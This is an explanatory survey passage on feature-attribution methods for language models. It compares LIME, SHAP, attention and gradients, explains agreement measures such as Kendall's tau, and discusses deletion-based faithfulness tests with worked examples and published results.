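The result applies most directly to methods that delete words, because deletion changes the length of the text. Masking keeps the length fixed, and a one-layer transformer can then be additive. If the mask always had the same *g* as the word it replaced, the denominator would never change and each word would contribute a fixed amount. In the three-word model, the mask's *g* is 1 and the words' are 5, 3 and 2, so masking changes the denominator and the output isn't additive. How badly an additive explanation fits a masked text therefore depends partly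 on the mask token.

Leemann and colleagues propose a surrogate called SLALOM, which gives each token two scores. The token's value is its effect on its own, and its importance is how strongly it counts when combined with other tokens. The three-word model uses the same two quantities, *v* and *g*. Four pairs of scores, one for each word and one for the mask, reproduce all eight of its outputs exactly, which no list of single scores can do.

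SLALOM could describe "film" as having no effect of its own but diluting the other words. SHAP's −0.29 for "film" does not distinguish dilution from an effect of the word itself. Leemann and colleagues report that SLALOM predicts the behaviour of real language models substantially better than other surrogates, or about as well with a fraction of the computation. It is still an approximation for a model with many layers, and readers have to interpret two numbers per word.

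### Different neighbourhoods around the same input

The linear surrogates that LIME and SHAP fit can be wrong in different places. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) develops this idea into a common framework, showing that eight methods all fit a linear surrogate to the model near one input. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood (the set of changed inputs and their weights) and in whether the surrogate has to match the model's outputs or its gradients.

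| Method | Neighbourhood | What the surrogate matches |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Units removed, with more weight on inputs close to the original | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Units removed, with the Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion (leave-one-out) | One unit singled out at a time | Outputs |
| C-LIME | Random noise added to the input numbers | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Random noise added to the input numbers | Gradients |
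| Plain gradient | The same, as the noise shrinks to zero | Gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | The whole input scaled by a factor between 0 and 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient × Input | The same, with the factor close to 1 | Gradients |

Suppose each word adds a fixed amount to a model's output, regardless of which other words are present. KernelSHAP, leave-one-out and LIME without its penalty then all return the same scores, provided they use the same mask and the same output. If they share a mask and output but still disagree, the cause is sampling error or interactions between words.

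Han and colleagues also proved what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. The best linear surrogate for a model is defined here as the one with the smallest worst error over all inputs. However accurate an explanation is in its own neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as that surrogate's worst error over all inputs.

For the three-word review, this unavoidable error is at least 0.51. "Charming" and "film, dull" together contain each word once, as do "dull" and "film, charming", so a linear surrogate must predict the same total for both pairs. The model's totals are 3 − 0.67 = 2.33 and −1.2 + 1.5 = 0.3, which differ by 2.03. The sizes of the surrogate's four errors must therefore add up to at least 2.03, so at least one of them is 0.51 or more.

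KernelSHAP's surrogate is exact on the original review and the fully masked one, but off by 0.96 on "charming" alone. With its default width, LIME's surrogate is within 0.02 of the model on the original review but off by 0.59 on the fully masked one. Each surrogate fits best under its own weighting, so which explanation is better depends on which changed inputs matter to the user.

Han and colleagues propose a sanity check for choosing between methods. If the model is linear, some setting of the method should recover it exactly. This check helps separate real disagreement from differences in units. Suppose a credit score is 3 times income in thousands of pounds, and an applicant earns £40,000. The gradient is 3, while Integrated Gradients and SHAP with a reference income of zero both give 120. These results are consistent because 3 is the change in score per £1,000 of income, while 120 is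 the contribution of the full £40,000.

Developers normally test a fitted model on data it was not fitted to, but Han and colleagues know of no LIME software that tests the surrogate on held-out perturbations. The surrogate can therefore overfit when there are few perturbations.

The table omits attention weights because they are not fitted to the output. When LIME and SHAP disagree, a user can ask which neighbourhood suits the question, but no choice of neighbourhood turns an attention weight into an estimate of how the output changes. DeepLIFT, on which Deep-SHAP builds, does not fit the framework either, although it scores effects on the output.

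### What SHAP scores cannot show about nearby inputs

A loan applicant may want to know whether a slightly higher income would improve her score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that, for sufficiently flexible models, neither SHAP nor Integrated Gradients can answer this kind of question. The theorem covers every method that, like these two, is both complete, meaning that its scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline output, and linear, meaning that its scores for the sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each. LIME is not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. With equal weights, its three scores for the film review add up to 0.91, but the outputs for the original review and the fully masked review differ by 0.6.

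The theorem applies to models that can behave differently in different regions, as piecewise linear functions can. For any feature score and any way the output could vary with that feature near the input, there is such a model with exactly that score and local behaviour.

Suppose two models award points based only on income, and the applicant earns £40,000. Both models give 10 points at £40,000 and 0 at the baseline income of £20,000. Near £40,000, the first model adds a point for every extra £1,000 and the second subtracts one. A complete method must give income a score of +10 in both models, so the score doesn't show whether earning more would help the applicant. If a third model is identical to the first near £40,000 but gives 30 points at £20,000, its score for income is −20. The scores depend on the model's output at the baseline, which can be far from the applicant.

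*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* concludes that a user who relies only on the scores can do no better than random guessing at distinguishing models with different local behaviour, because the score places no limit at all on that behaviour. This is a stronger result than the fact that some different models share the same scores, which is true of any summary because summaries lose information. Lundberg and Lee's sickness score, in which a cough has a share of +1 although curing it raises the total, is a small example of the same problem.

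The theorem proves that such models exist, not that trained models often behave like this. The second one, for example, couldn't be a credit model in which income always helps. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that a single local explanation of a complex model reveals nothing about its decision function unless one can assume that the function is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby. Developers who publish SHAP scores would then also need to provide evidence for one of those assumptions, which is demanding because people mostly use these methods on models whose behaviour they can't describe in advance.

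The scores still divide the gap between the output and the baseline, as they are defined to do. Answering the applicant's question requires running the model again with her income raised by £1,000, which immediately distinguishes the first two models. This becomes harder when the question involves many features that could change together.

Scoring features individually can also fail for simple models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents an impossibility result that requires only one group of interacting features, and proposes scoring groups instead. Suppose a model returns 1 if a review contains both "not" and "bad", and 0 otherwise. SHAP gives each word 0.5, which wrongly suggests that "not" alone would produce half the effect. A single score of 1 for the pair describes this model exactly. However, the groups have to be chosen well, because a single group containing the whole review would always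 fit but explain nothing.

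## How to measure agreement, and how much there is

LIME scores, SHAP scores and attention weights are different quantities, so some disagreement between them is unavoidable. Several studies have measured how much they disagree on real models. The results depend partly on how each study defines agreement, because two explanations can highlight the same words but rank them differently, or give the same ranking with opposite signs.

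### Kendall's tau and six other measures

Kendall's tau, which Jain and Wallace used in 2019, is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In the three-word review, attention ranks "film" first, "dull" second and "charming" last. KernelSHAP's scores for the same words are −0.29, −1.14 and +2.04. Ranked by absolute value, these scores reverse the attention order, so tau is −1. Ranked by signed value, they put "film" above "dull", as attention does. That is the only one of the three pairs that matches, so tau is (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3.

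Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, proposed six measures of agreement after interviewing 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two said they almost always explain a prediction with more than one method, and 21 had often seen the explanations disagree. Most look at the top five to ten features. The data scientists said two explanations disagree when they differ in their top features, the order or signs of those features, or the relative order of two features of interest, such as salary and credit score in a loan decision. All but one thought the sizes of the scores are not comparable across methods, and none of the six measures compares sizes directly.

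The table applies the measures to the review. The first four use only the top *k* words by size (here *k* = 2), and the last two use all three words.

| Measure | Definition | Attention and SHAP | LIME and SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top *k* words that both lists contain | 1/2 | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share that both lists contain in the same position | 1/2 | 1 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both lists contain with the same sign | 0 | 1 |
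| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and the same sign | 0 | 1 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two sets of ranks | −1 | 1 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of word pairs in the same order | 0 | 1 |

LIME and SHAP agree fully on every measure, even though LIME's default settings give "charming" a score of +1.56 and KernelSHAP gives it +2.04. How much attention and SHAP agree depends on the measure. Both place "dull" second, so their rank agreement is 1/2. Their sign agreement is 0 because SHAP gives "dull" a negative score and attention weights can't be negative.

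Feature agreement also depends on *k*. Between attention and SHAP, it is 0 for the top word, 1/2 for the top two and 1 for the top three. The last value is always 1 because the review has only three words.

The measures also have different chance levels. Two unrelated rankings of *M* words share *k*/*M* of their top *k* words on average. Their average rank agreement is 1/*M*, their pairwise rank agreement is 1/2, and their tau and rank correlation are 0. A feature agreement of 0.7 can therefore be no better than chance, while a rank agreement of 0.2 in a long text is far above it. (Without ties, pairwise rank agreement is just tau on another scale, (1 + tau)/2.)

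Rank agreement is strict because it counts only words that have the same position in both lists. If one method's top five words are *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e* and another's are *x*, *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, the lists share four words in the same relative order, but their rank agreement is 0.

### LIME, SHAP and attention on text classifiers

In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) compared attention with LIME, Grad-SHAP, Deep-SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on two models. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, they turned attention into word scores by rollout. For a BiLSTM, the kind of recurrent network that Jain and Wallace had studied, they used the raw attention weights.

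Two of their five datasets contain film reviews (SST-2 and IMDb), and the other three contain pairs of texts. For MNLI and SNLI, the model predicts whether one sentence follows from another. For the Quora dataset, it predicts whether two questions are duplicates. Neely and colleagues trained each model three times per dataset with different random seeds, then explained 500 test examples for each trained model. LIME used 1,000 perturbations per example and masked tokens instead of deleting them.

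The table gives the range of the mean tau across datasets.

| Methods | DistilBERT, all five datasets | BiLSTM, reviews | BiLSTM, text pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and LIME | 0.13–0.27 | 0.13–0.20 | 0.04–0.22 |
| Attention and Grad-SHAP | 0.05–0.19 | 0.11–0.22 | 0.02–0.25 |
| Attention and Deep-SHAP | 0.13–0.23 | 0.14–0.23 | 0.10–0.29 |
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.11–0.29 | 0.50–0.65 | 0.21–0.33 |
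| LIME and Grad-SHAP | 0.09–0.24 | 0.50–0.65 | 0.20–0.32 |
| LIME and Deep-SHAP | 0.01–0.12 | 0.44–0.56 | 0.16–0.23 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.04–0.18 | 0.70–0.81 | 0.22–0.40 |
| Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.39–0.55 | 0.94–0.97 | 0.65–0.81 |

On DistilBERT, rollout and LIME put between 56% and 63% of token pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. These are averages, and individual texts vary widely. For rollout and LIME on SST-2, tau had a mean of 0.14 and a standard deviation of 0.18. If tau is roughly normally distributed, it is negative for more than a fifth of the sentences.

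The BiLSTM results were quite different. On the IMDb reviews, LIME and Integrated Gradients had a tau of 0.65, and only attention agreed poorly with the other methods. On text pairs, the other methods agreed less with one another, while attention's agreement with them was about as low as on reviews. This model hardly needs its attention layer, since replacing the learned weights with equal ones changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point on every dataset. Its weights may therefore contain little information about which words were important. But explanations don't necessarily agree more when a model needs attention. Equal weights cut DistilBERT's accuracy on MNLI from 78% to 60%, and rollout's tau with LIME on that dataset was still only 0.27.

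On DistilBERT, attention agreed with the other methods more than they agreed with one another. An earlier version of the study, *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021), averaged the results after leaving out pairs of methods with closely related algorithms, such as Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP. On DistilBERT, the other methods had an average tau of 0.17 with attention and 0.11 with one another. On the BiLSTM, the averages were 0.18 with attention and 0.43 with one another.

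Jain and Wallace argued against blaming noise for attention's low correlations, because gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed better with each other than with attention. This argument works for a recurrent network. It is weaker for DistilBERT, where the established methods don't agree with each other either, so noise could be lowering all the correlations.

The low agreement between Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP is harder to justify than the other disagreements, because both methods are meant to approximate SHAP values. When two estimates of the same quantity produce nearly unrelated rankings, at least one is probably inaccurate, unless most tokens have values so close to zero that their order is noise. The two methods had a tau of at least 0.70 on the BiLSTM's reviews, so the approximations seem to work better in the simpler model.

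Neely and colleagues also tested attention flow, which Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had described as a Shapley value explanation. Its tau was 0.02 to 0.12 with Grad-SHAP and 0.12 to 0.23 with Deep-SHAP. Attention flow divides up a different quantity than these methods do, so the shared Shapley name is no reason to expect them to agree. Neely and colleagues left out the IMDb reviews because they were too long for the flow computation.

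The paper doesn't specify whether the rankings used signed scores or absolute values, a choice that changed tau from −1 to −1/3 in the three-word review. Signed rankings would lower attention's agreement with the other methods, since a word that counts strongly against the label would rank last for LIME but might well have a large attention weight. This could not explain the low agreement among LIME, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which all produce signed scores.

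### Similar heatmaps with a tau near zero

Tau can be misleading. Neely and colleagues coloured the words of one SST-2 sentence by their importance to DistilBERT, and the heatmaps look much alike. Every method except Integrated Gradients highlights "technically", yet the average tau across all the methods is 0.01.

Most of the word pairs that Kendall's tau compares contain no important word. Suppose two methods rank the same word first and order the rest independently of each other. Of the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs in a text of *n* words, only the *n* − 1 that include the top word are certain to match, so the expected tau is 2/*n*. This is 0.1 for a text of 20 words and 0.01 for one of 200, although a reader who looks only at the darkest word would see complete agreement.

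Comparing only the top *k* words avoids this problem but requires choosing *k*. Neely and colleagues doubt that anyone can do so systematically across models, tasks and datasets.

Low values of tau can also reflect real differences. In an MNLI example, the first sentence is about many more people who still need help, and the second says that 10,000 people do. The average tau is 0.05, and the heatmaps highlight visibly different words.

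### Whether disagreement counts against attention

Several papers after 2019 treated higher agreement with established methods as proof that a new kind of attention was more faithful. Neely and colleagues argue that researchers should stop doing this because the established methods don't agree with one another on transformers, similar explanations can have unrelated rankings, and there may be no single ideal ranking to match. For example, if two words together create a contradiction between sentences, it is unclear which should rank higher.

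The lack of agreement among the established methods is the strongest of these reasons. Anyone who rejects rollout for its tau of 0.13 with LIME on IMDb would also have to reject Grad-SHAP, whose tau with LIME on the same reviews is 0.09. The argument about ideal rankings doesn't justify disagreement between two methods meant to estimate the same number. None of this shows that attention is a good explanation, and Neely and colleagues take no position on that. In the 2021 version, they conclude that low agreement doesn't make the methods wrong, but that users can't treat them as interchangeable.

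In the 2021 version, they recommended diagnostic tests of each method instead. In the 2022 version, they suggested checking whether explanations match human intuition for the task, possibly alongside such tests. Checking against intuition alone is a poor replacement for measuring agreement, since it measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

### Tables, news and images

Krishna and colleagues compared KernelSHAP, which Neely and colleagues did not test, with LIME and four gradient methods: plain gradients, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. They either increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much or used far more samples than earlier work had recommended, so sampling error is unlikely to explain most of what they found.

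One of their datasets describes 4,937 criminal defendants by seven features. The models predicted whether COMPAS, a risk-assessment algorithm, had rated each defendant as high or low risk of reoffending. For a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on more than one defendant. KernelSHAP used all 128 subsets of the features, so its Shapley values were exact and approximation error can't explain the disagreement.

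Throughout, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. Methods from one pair disagreed with methods from the other, which is unsurprising because the first pair measures rates of change and the second measures contributions.

Feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement were somewhat higher than the other measures on this dataset. Part of the difference arises because any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6. The methods agreed less on a dataset of German loan applicants, but that dataset has 20 features, so rank agreement by chance is 1/20 instead of 1/7. Krishna and colleagues give the larger number of possible rankings as one likely reason for the lower agreement.

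They found severe disagreement on text. They trained an LSTM to sort sentences from news articles into four topics and compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average sentence. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. They describe this as disagreement on over 90% of the top words, which is an overstatement because rank agreement counts a word as a mismatch even if two methods rank it only one place apart. Feature agreement reached 0.61 for plain gradients and Gradient × Input. LIME's rank correlations with the other methods were mostly 0.4 to 0.6, and KernelSHAP's were 0.2 to 0.4.

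On images, LIME and KernelSHAP showed the opposite result and agreed closely. Both methods scored regions of each picture, taken from maps that outline the objects in it. Their rank correlation was 0.90, their feature agreement was 0.95, and their signed rank agreement, the strictest measure, was 0.82. Gradient methods score single pixels, and the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. The difference in units may explain much of this contrast, because a picture has far fewer regions than pixels, and the order of thousands of neighbouring pixels is likely to be mostly noise.

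Krishna and colleagues found much weaker agreement for text, and they tested no transformers or attention weights, so applying the 0.90 to language models would be a mistake.

### Attention beside SHAP in other tasks

Neither study compares attention with a model-agnostic version of SHAP. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) make this comparison in *Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection*. They trained BERT models to detect misogynous tweets in English and Italian, and used the partition explainer for SHAP.

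Their English model wrongly labelled "You are a smart woman" as misogynous. Removing "woman" lowered the probability of that label by 47.6 percentage points, while removing any other word changed it by at most about one point. The table shows three explanations of the error, with scores scaled so that their absolute values add up to about 1.

| Method | You | are | a | smart | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
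| SHAP | 0.00 | −0.14 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.78 |
| Gradients | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.17 | +0.18 | −0.09 | −0.35 | −0.20 |

SHAP and gradients both rank "woman" first, but Integrated Gradients gives it a negative score, as if the word had counted against the misogynous label. Ranking words by the size of their scores hides this difference, since SHAP's tau is 0.2 with each of the other two methods. Ranking by signed value gives a tau of +0.6 with gradients and −0.6 with Integrated Gradients. A study that reported only the tau based on size would have found the two methods equally close to SHAP, although only gradients point to the word that caused the error.

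Attanasio and colleagues compared attention maps from individual heads. One head in the third layer concentrated on "a", another head in the same layer did not, and a head in the tenth layer linked "smart" and "woman". They found no consistent pattern and advise against using attention to explain these classifiers. This supports the point that picking a few heads by eye can justify almost any explanation. They didn't test rollout or other combined scores, so the result is weak evidence about those. They also used only a handful of worked examples, judged the plausibility of the explanations themselves, and didn't report correlations between attention and SHAP.

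In *Explainable News Summarization*, Aswani and Shetty (2024) measured correlations for transformers that write summaries. BART wrote one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles from XSum, and PEGASUS wrote longer summaries of 500 articles from a dataset of CNN and *Daily Mail* news. Aswani and Shetty combined the token scores into one score for each sentence of the article.

| Methods | Rank correlation, XSum | Rank correlation, CNN/*Daily Mail* |
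|---|---|---|
| Attention and DeepLIFT | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Attention and Grad-SHAP | – | 0.44 |
| Attention and LIME | 0.10 | – |
| LIME and Grad-SHAP | 0.15 | 0.17 |

(A dash means the paper's text doesn't discuss a figure for that pair.) LIME was the outlier on both datasets, while attention agreed moderately with the gradient-based methods. That is a better result for attention than on DistilBERT, but the studies differed in the model, the units scored and the measure of agreement. Scoring whole sentences may average out some of the noise among single tokens.

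Aswani and Shetty then tried to reduce the disagreement. They grouped each article's sentences by meaning, had the model summarise each group separately, and explained those summaries. On articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, feature agreement between attention and Grad-SHAP on the top four sentences rose from 0.33 to 0.67. They conclude that explaining smaller segments reduces disagreement.

The rise may come largely from the measure, because chance overlap is higher in shorter texts. Two unrelated rankings share on average 20% of their top four sentences in an article of 20 sentences, but 50% in a segment of eight and 100% in a segment of four. Pairwise rank agreement, whose chance level doesn't depend on length, did not improve. For attention and DeepLIFT on XSum, it fell from 0.75 to 0.68, and their rank correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.43. The new explanations also describe summaries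 of segments, which can differ from the summary the user wanted to understand.

The idea came from Laberge and colleagues (2024), who divide the possible inputs into regions where the model behaves additively. Methods should agree better within such a region because there are few interactions to split among features. Grouping sentences by topic doesn't ensure this, since a model's response to sentences on one topic can still depend on how their words combine.

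### How people choose between conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from companies, to compare explanations of the neural network's predictions about defendants. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations and could choose one of the two or answer that it depends. In 68% of the responses, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

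When participants saw explanations disagree, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option, and Gradient × Input in only 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's general reputation, such as its theory or how recently it was published. Another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition, and 23% were about LIME and SHAP being suited to tabular data. None of these reasons involved checking the explanation against the model.

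Choosing an explanation by intuition is risky in this setting. One participant noticed that Gradient × Input had marked only age and race as influential and suspected that the data was biased. An auditor may need to know this, but someone who expects a fair model could dismiss the explanation as implausible.

The study's most prominent result, that 86% of responses relied on arbitrary rules or gave no way to resolve disagreements, is based on 14 people. Of the 25 participants, 20 had used explanation methods before, 19 of those answered questions about their own work, and 14 had encountered disagreements in that work. Seven of the 14 followed personal rules, such as picking the method that was easiest to implement. Five had no answer, and two proposed measuring how closely each explanation matches the model. The result is a useful warning about what some practitioners do, but the sample is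 too small to estimate how common it is.

### Training a model so that its explanations agree

Developers can also reduce disagreement by changing the model. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, add a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, so that the network learns to predict accurately and to produce matching explanations:

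loss = (1 − λ) × prediction loss − λ × [μ × Spearman + (1 − μ) × Pearson]

Both correlations compare plain gradients with Integrated Gradients. Raising λ puts more weight on agreement, and μ divides that weight between the two correlations. (The paper prints a plus sign before the second λ, but this is apparently a mistake, since minimising that sum would push the explanations apart.) Both correlations are needed because each can miss a kind of agreement. Scores that are nearly equal can have a Pearson correlation of almost 1 but very different ranks. Scores with the same sizes but different signs can have a Spearman correlation of 1 and a Pearson correlation of −0.83.

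They tested this on small neural networks for three tabular datasets. On California house prices with λ = 0.5, pairwise rank agreement on new data rose from 87% to 96% between the two explanation methods used in the loss. It also rose from 56% to 79% between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not used in the loss. Accuracy fell as λ increased but stayed above that of logistic regression, and on an electricity dataset it fell by less than two percentage points.

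A plausible reason is that the training makes the model more nearly linear around each input. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a reference input to the real one, and the simplest way to make that average match the gradient at the real input is to keep the gradient constant along the path. LIME and SHAP should also agree better on a more linear model. This explanation is consistent with the improved agreement for methods that were not included in the training loss.

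If the model has become simpler, the explanations may describe it better. But the loss rewards only matching scores, and Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that consensus alone does not make a model more interpretable. They suggest that it may justify more trust in the explanations and make the choice of method matter less. The claim about trust is harder to defend, because a developer who has trained a model for agreement can't present that agreement as independent evidence. The procedure also produces a new model, so it can't explain a decision that an existing model has already made.

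Even without such training, two methods can agree because they share an algorithm or a flaw. Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP had a tau of up to 0.97 on the BiLSTM. But Grad-SHAP is built on Integrated Gradients, so their agreement is little evidence that either is right. LIME and KernelSHAP can share a badly chosen mask token.

LIME and SHAP also agree on Lundberg and Lee's sickness score, which is 5 for one symptom but only 2 for both. For a patient with a fever and a cough, SHAP gives each symptom +1. LIME with equal weights gives each +5, because nearly all its perturbations remove one or both symptoms, and 5 per symptom fits those exactly. The two methods agree on sign and rank the symptoms as equally important, but both would mislead the patient, because curing the cough would raise the score from 2 to 5.

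## How to test which explanation is faithful

Two explanations can agree and both be misleading, so a test of faithfulness has to compare them with the model's behavior. The usual test is deletion, which removes the words an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the model's output falls. For the sickness score, running the model once without the cough is enough to show that both explanations mislead the patient.

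### Removing the top words and running the model again

A deletion test needs only the model's inputs and outputs.

1. Record the model's score for the label it predicted.
2. Rank the tokens by their attribution scores.
3. Mask the top *k* tokens and record the new score.
4. Go back to the original text, mask everything except the top *k* tokens, and record that score too.
5. Repeat for several values of *k* and many texts, and average the results.
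6. Do the same with random rankings, to find out what masking does by itself.

These runs give two measures:

comprehensiveness = score for the whole text − score without the top *k* tokens

sufficiency = score for the whole text − score with only the top *k* tokens

If an explanation correctly identifies the words the model relied on, removing them should lower the score a lot (high comprehensiveness), and keeping only those words should barely lower it (low sufficiency).

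For the three-word review, every number comes from the table of eight outputs.

| Ranking | Comprehensiveness, *k* = 1 | Sufficiency, *k* = 1 | Comprehensiveness, *k* = 2 | Sufficiency, *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (film, dull) | −0.40 | 0.60 | −2.40 | 1.27 |
| LIME and SHAP by size (charming, dull) | 1.27 | −2.40 | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| SHAP by signed value (charming, film) | 1.27 | −2.40 | 1.80 | −0.90 |

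Masking "film", the top word for attention, raises the output from 0.6 to 1. Masking "charming", the top word for LIME and SHAP, lowers it by 1.27 and changes the prediction from positive to negative. Comprehensiveness is the drop in output after masking, and it averages about −0.01 for a word picked at random. Attention's top word scores −0.4, so attention does worse than chance on this review.

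Keeping only "charming" gives an output of 3, so its sufficiency is 0.6 − 3 = −2.4. A negative value means that the kept words support the label more strongly on their own than the whole text does. Here, "film" and "dull" were holding the score down. Under the rule that lower is better, −2.4 is an excellent result, and "charming" is enough for a favourable verdict. But its output of 3 is further from 0.6 than the output of 0 from "film" alone. Values near zero show that the kept words reproduce the output. The distinction matters less for probabilities. If a model gives its label a probability of 0.98, sufficiency can't fall below −0.02, because no selection of words can raise the probability above 1.

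The tester also has to choose whether to rank words by absolute or signed score. "Dull" has SHAP's second-largest absolute score, but it counts against the favourable verdict, so masking it offsets part of the fall in output from masking "charming". Masking the two words with the largest absolute scores lowers the output by 0.6, while masking the two with the highest signed scores lowers it by 1.8, making the same explanation look three times as good.

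### SHAP and attention on BERT classifiers

Eggen and colleagues used deletion tests to compare SHAP with their attention-based Shapley methods. Using publicly available BERT classifiers for SST-2 sentences, IMDb reviews and AG News articles, they masked the top 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, ranked by the size of their attribution scores. In another test, they kept only the top 20% and used an F1 score to measure how well the model's new labels matched its original ones.

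| Method | SST-2 comp. | SST-2 suff. | IMDb comp. | IMDb suff. | AG News comp. | AG News suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.070 | 0.279 | 0.039 | 0.302 | 0.020 | 0.296 |
| Attention from the classification token | 0.134 | 0.221 | 0.133 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.208 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.152 | 0.191 | 0.115 | 0.229 | 0.086 | 0.201 |
| Gradient-weighted attention from the classification token | 0.227 | 0.153 | 0.236 | 0.208 | 0.144 | 0.170 |
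| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.149 | 0.178 | 0.179 | 0.163 | 0.160 |

The scores look small partly because the formula divides by five, although only three levels of masking contribute to comprehensiveness. SHAP's 0.219 on SST-2 therefore corresponds to an average fall of about 0.37. The sufficiency formula also includes a fully masked text, which adds the same amount to every method's score on a dataset, so only the differences between methods are informative.

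Raw attention, averaged over all layers and heads, beat random scores on every dataset, so it contains some information about which words matter. SHAP did better than raw attention on every dataset, but weighting attention by its gradients closed most of the gap. On SST-2, the difference between gradient-weighted attention and SHAP is within the margin of error, which is about 0.013 for each.

The choice of row mattered as much as the gradients. Grad-SAM combines the rows of all tokens, and on IMDb its comprehensiveness was half that of the version using only the classification token's row. It was also lower than the comprehensiveness of that row's raw attention weights.

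On IMDb, gradient-weighted attention scored clearly higher on comprehensiveness than SHAP (0.236 against 0.178), possibly because SHAP had too few model runs for long reviews. Eggen and colleagues don't state how many it had. They report sampling 100 groups of tokens per text, but only for the attention variants whose Shapley values they couldn't compute exactly. For SST-2 sentences of at most 15 tokens, they also computed exact Shapley values of the model's output, and SHAP scored about the same as these (0.216 against 0.215). SHAP fell clearly behind only on the longest texts, as one would expect if it had too few runs.

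Ranking words by the size of their scores, regardless of sign, may also have put SHAP at a disadvantage. Gradient-weighted attention discards negative gradients, so its top words all support the label, while SHAP's can include words that count against it. But neither reason explains why SHAP had better sufficiency and a higher F1 score on the same reviews (0.859, compared with 0.812 for gradient-weighted attention). The IMDb result shows that a method can be better at finding words whose removal hurts the prediction but worse at finding words that are enough to preserve it.

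The F1 test has less room to separate methods than it appears to, because even randomly chosen tokens can score high. On AG News, keeping a random fifth of the tokens scored 0.746, compared with 0.897 for raw attention and 0.936 for SHAP.

Eggen and colleagues left out LIME and tested only one trained model per dataset. The margins of error therefore cover variation between texts but not between models, so another training run could change the order of methods with similar scores.

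### An older ranking that put gradients first

In an earlier comparison, *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) tested LIME but not attention. They trained convolutional networks, LSTMs and BERT models on sentence pairs, film reviews and tweets, with five random seeds for each. They then masked tokens in steps of 10%, from none to all, and measured the area under the curve of lost accuracy. Gradient methods were the most faithful. LIME, leave-one-out and Shapley value sampling (which estimates Shapley values from a fixed number of random perturbations) were considerably less faithful.

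This seems to conflict with SHAP's good results in 2025, but the studies differ in ways that could reverse a ranking. Atanasova and colleagues measured how well the model still classified the texts, so a fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.55 did not affect the result if the label stayed the same. The test by Eggen and colleagues would record a fall of 0.44. The studies also used different algorithms to estimate Shapley values, and Eggen and colleagues did not include plain input gradients. Neither study can therefore show whether gradients beat SHAP when SHAP has enough runs.

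Atanasova and colleagues' results also depended on how they turned each token's gradient vector into one number, so the claim that gradients are most faithful is true only of some versions. For BERT on sentence pairs, the gradient multiplied by the input had an overall score of 0.796 when they used the vector's length and 0.364 when they used its mean. They suggest that averaging hundreds of entries smooths out the differences between tokens.

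These overall scores average five properties, including agreement with human highlights and how well the explanation predicts the model's confidence, so a high score does not necessarily mean an explanation is faithful. LIME had the highest overall score for BERT on sentence pairs (0.809), even though gradient methods did better on faithfulness.

Readers also need to check whether higher or lower scores are better. Atanasova and colleagues' formula measures the area under the performance loss, so higher is better. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software library for comparing explanation methods, uses the same name for the measure but lists lower scores as better. That would be right for the area under the remaining performance.

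### SHAP and last-layer attention on reviews and tweets

Firmawan and Darnoto published a more recent comparison in July 2026, *Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models*. They trained four transformers on IMDb reviews and, separately, on tweets labelled as hate speech or not. For 200 texts from each dataset, they masked the top one, three or five tokens and measured the average absolute change in the model's confidence. The table gives the change for five tokens, in percentage points.

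| Model | IMDb, SHAP | IMDb, attention | Tweets, SHAP | Tweets, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 42.7 | 28.4 | 33.8 | 21.3 |
| RoBERTa | 47.1 | 31.7 | 37.4 | 23.5 |
| DistilBERT | 38.5 | 26.1 | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| DeBERTa | 49.3 | 33.2 | 39.8 | 25.1 |

SHAP won in all eight cases, and also with one or three tokens. The direction matches the result for raw attention in Eggen and colleagues' study. But the comparison uses only the last layer's average attention, so it provides little evidence about rollout or gradient-weighted attention.

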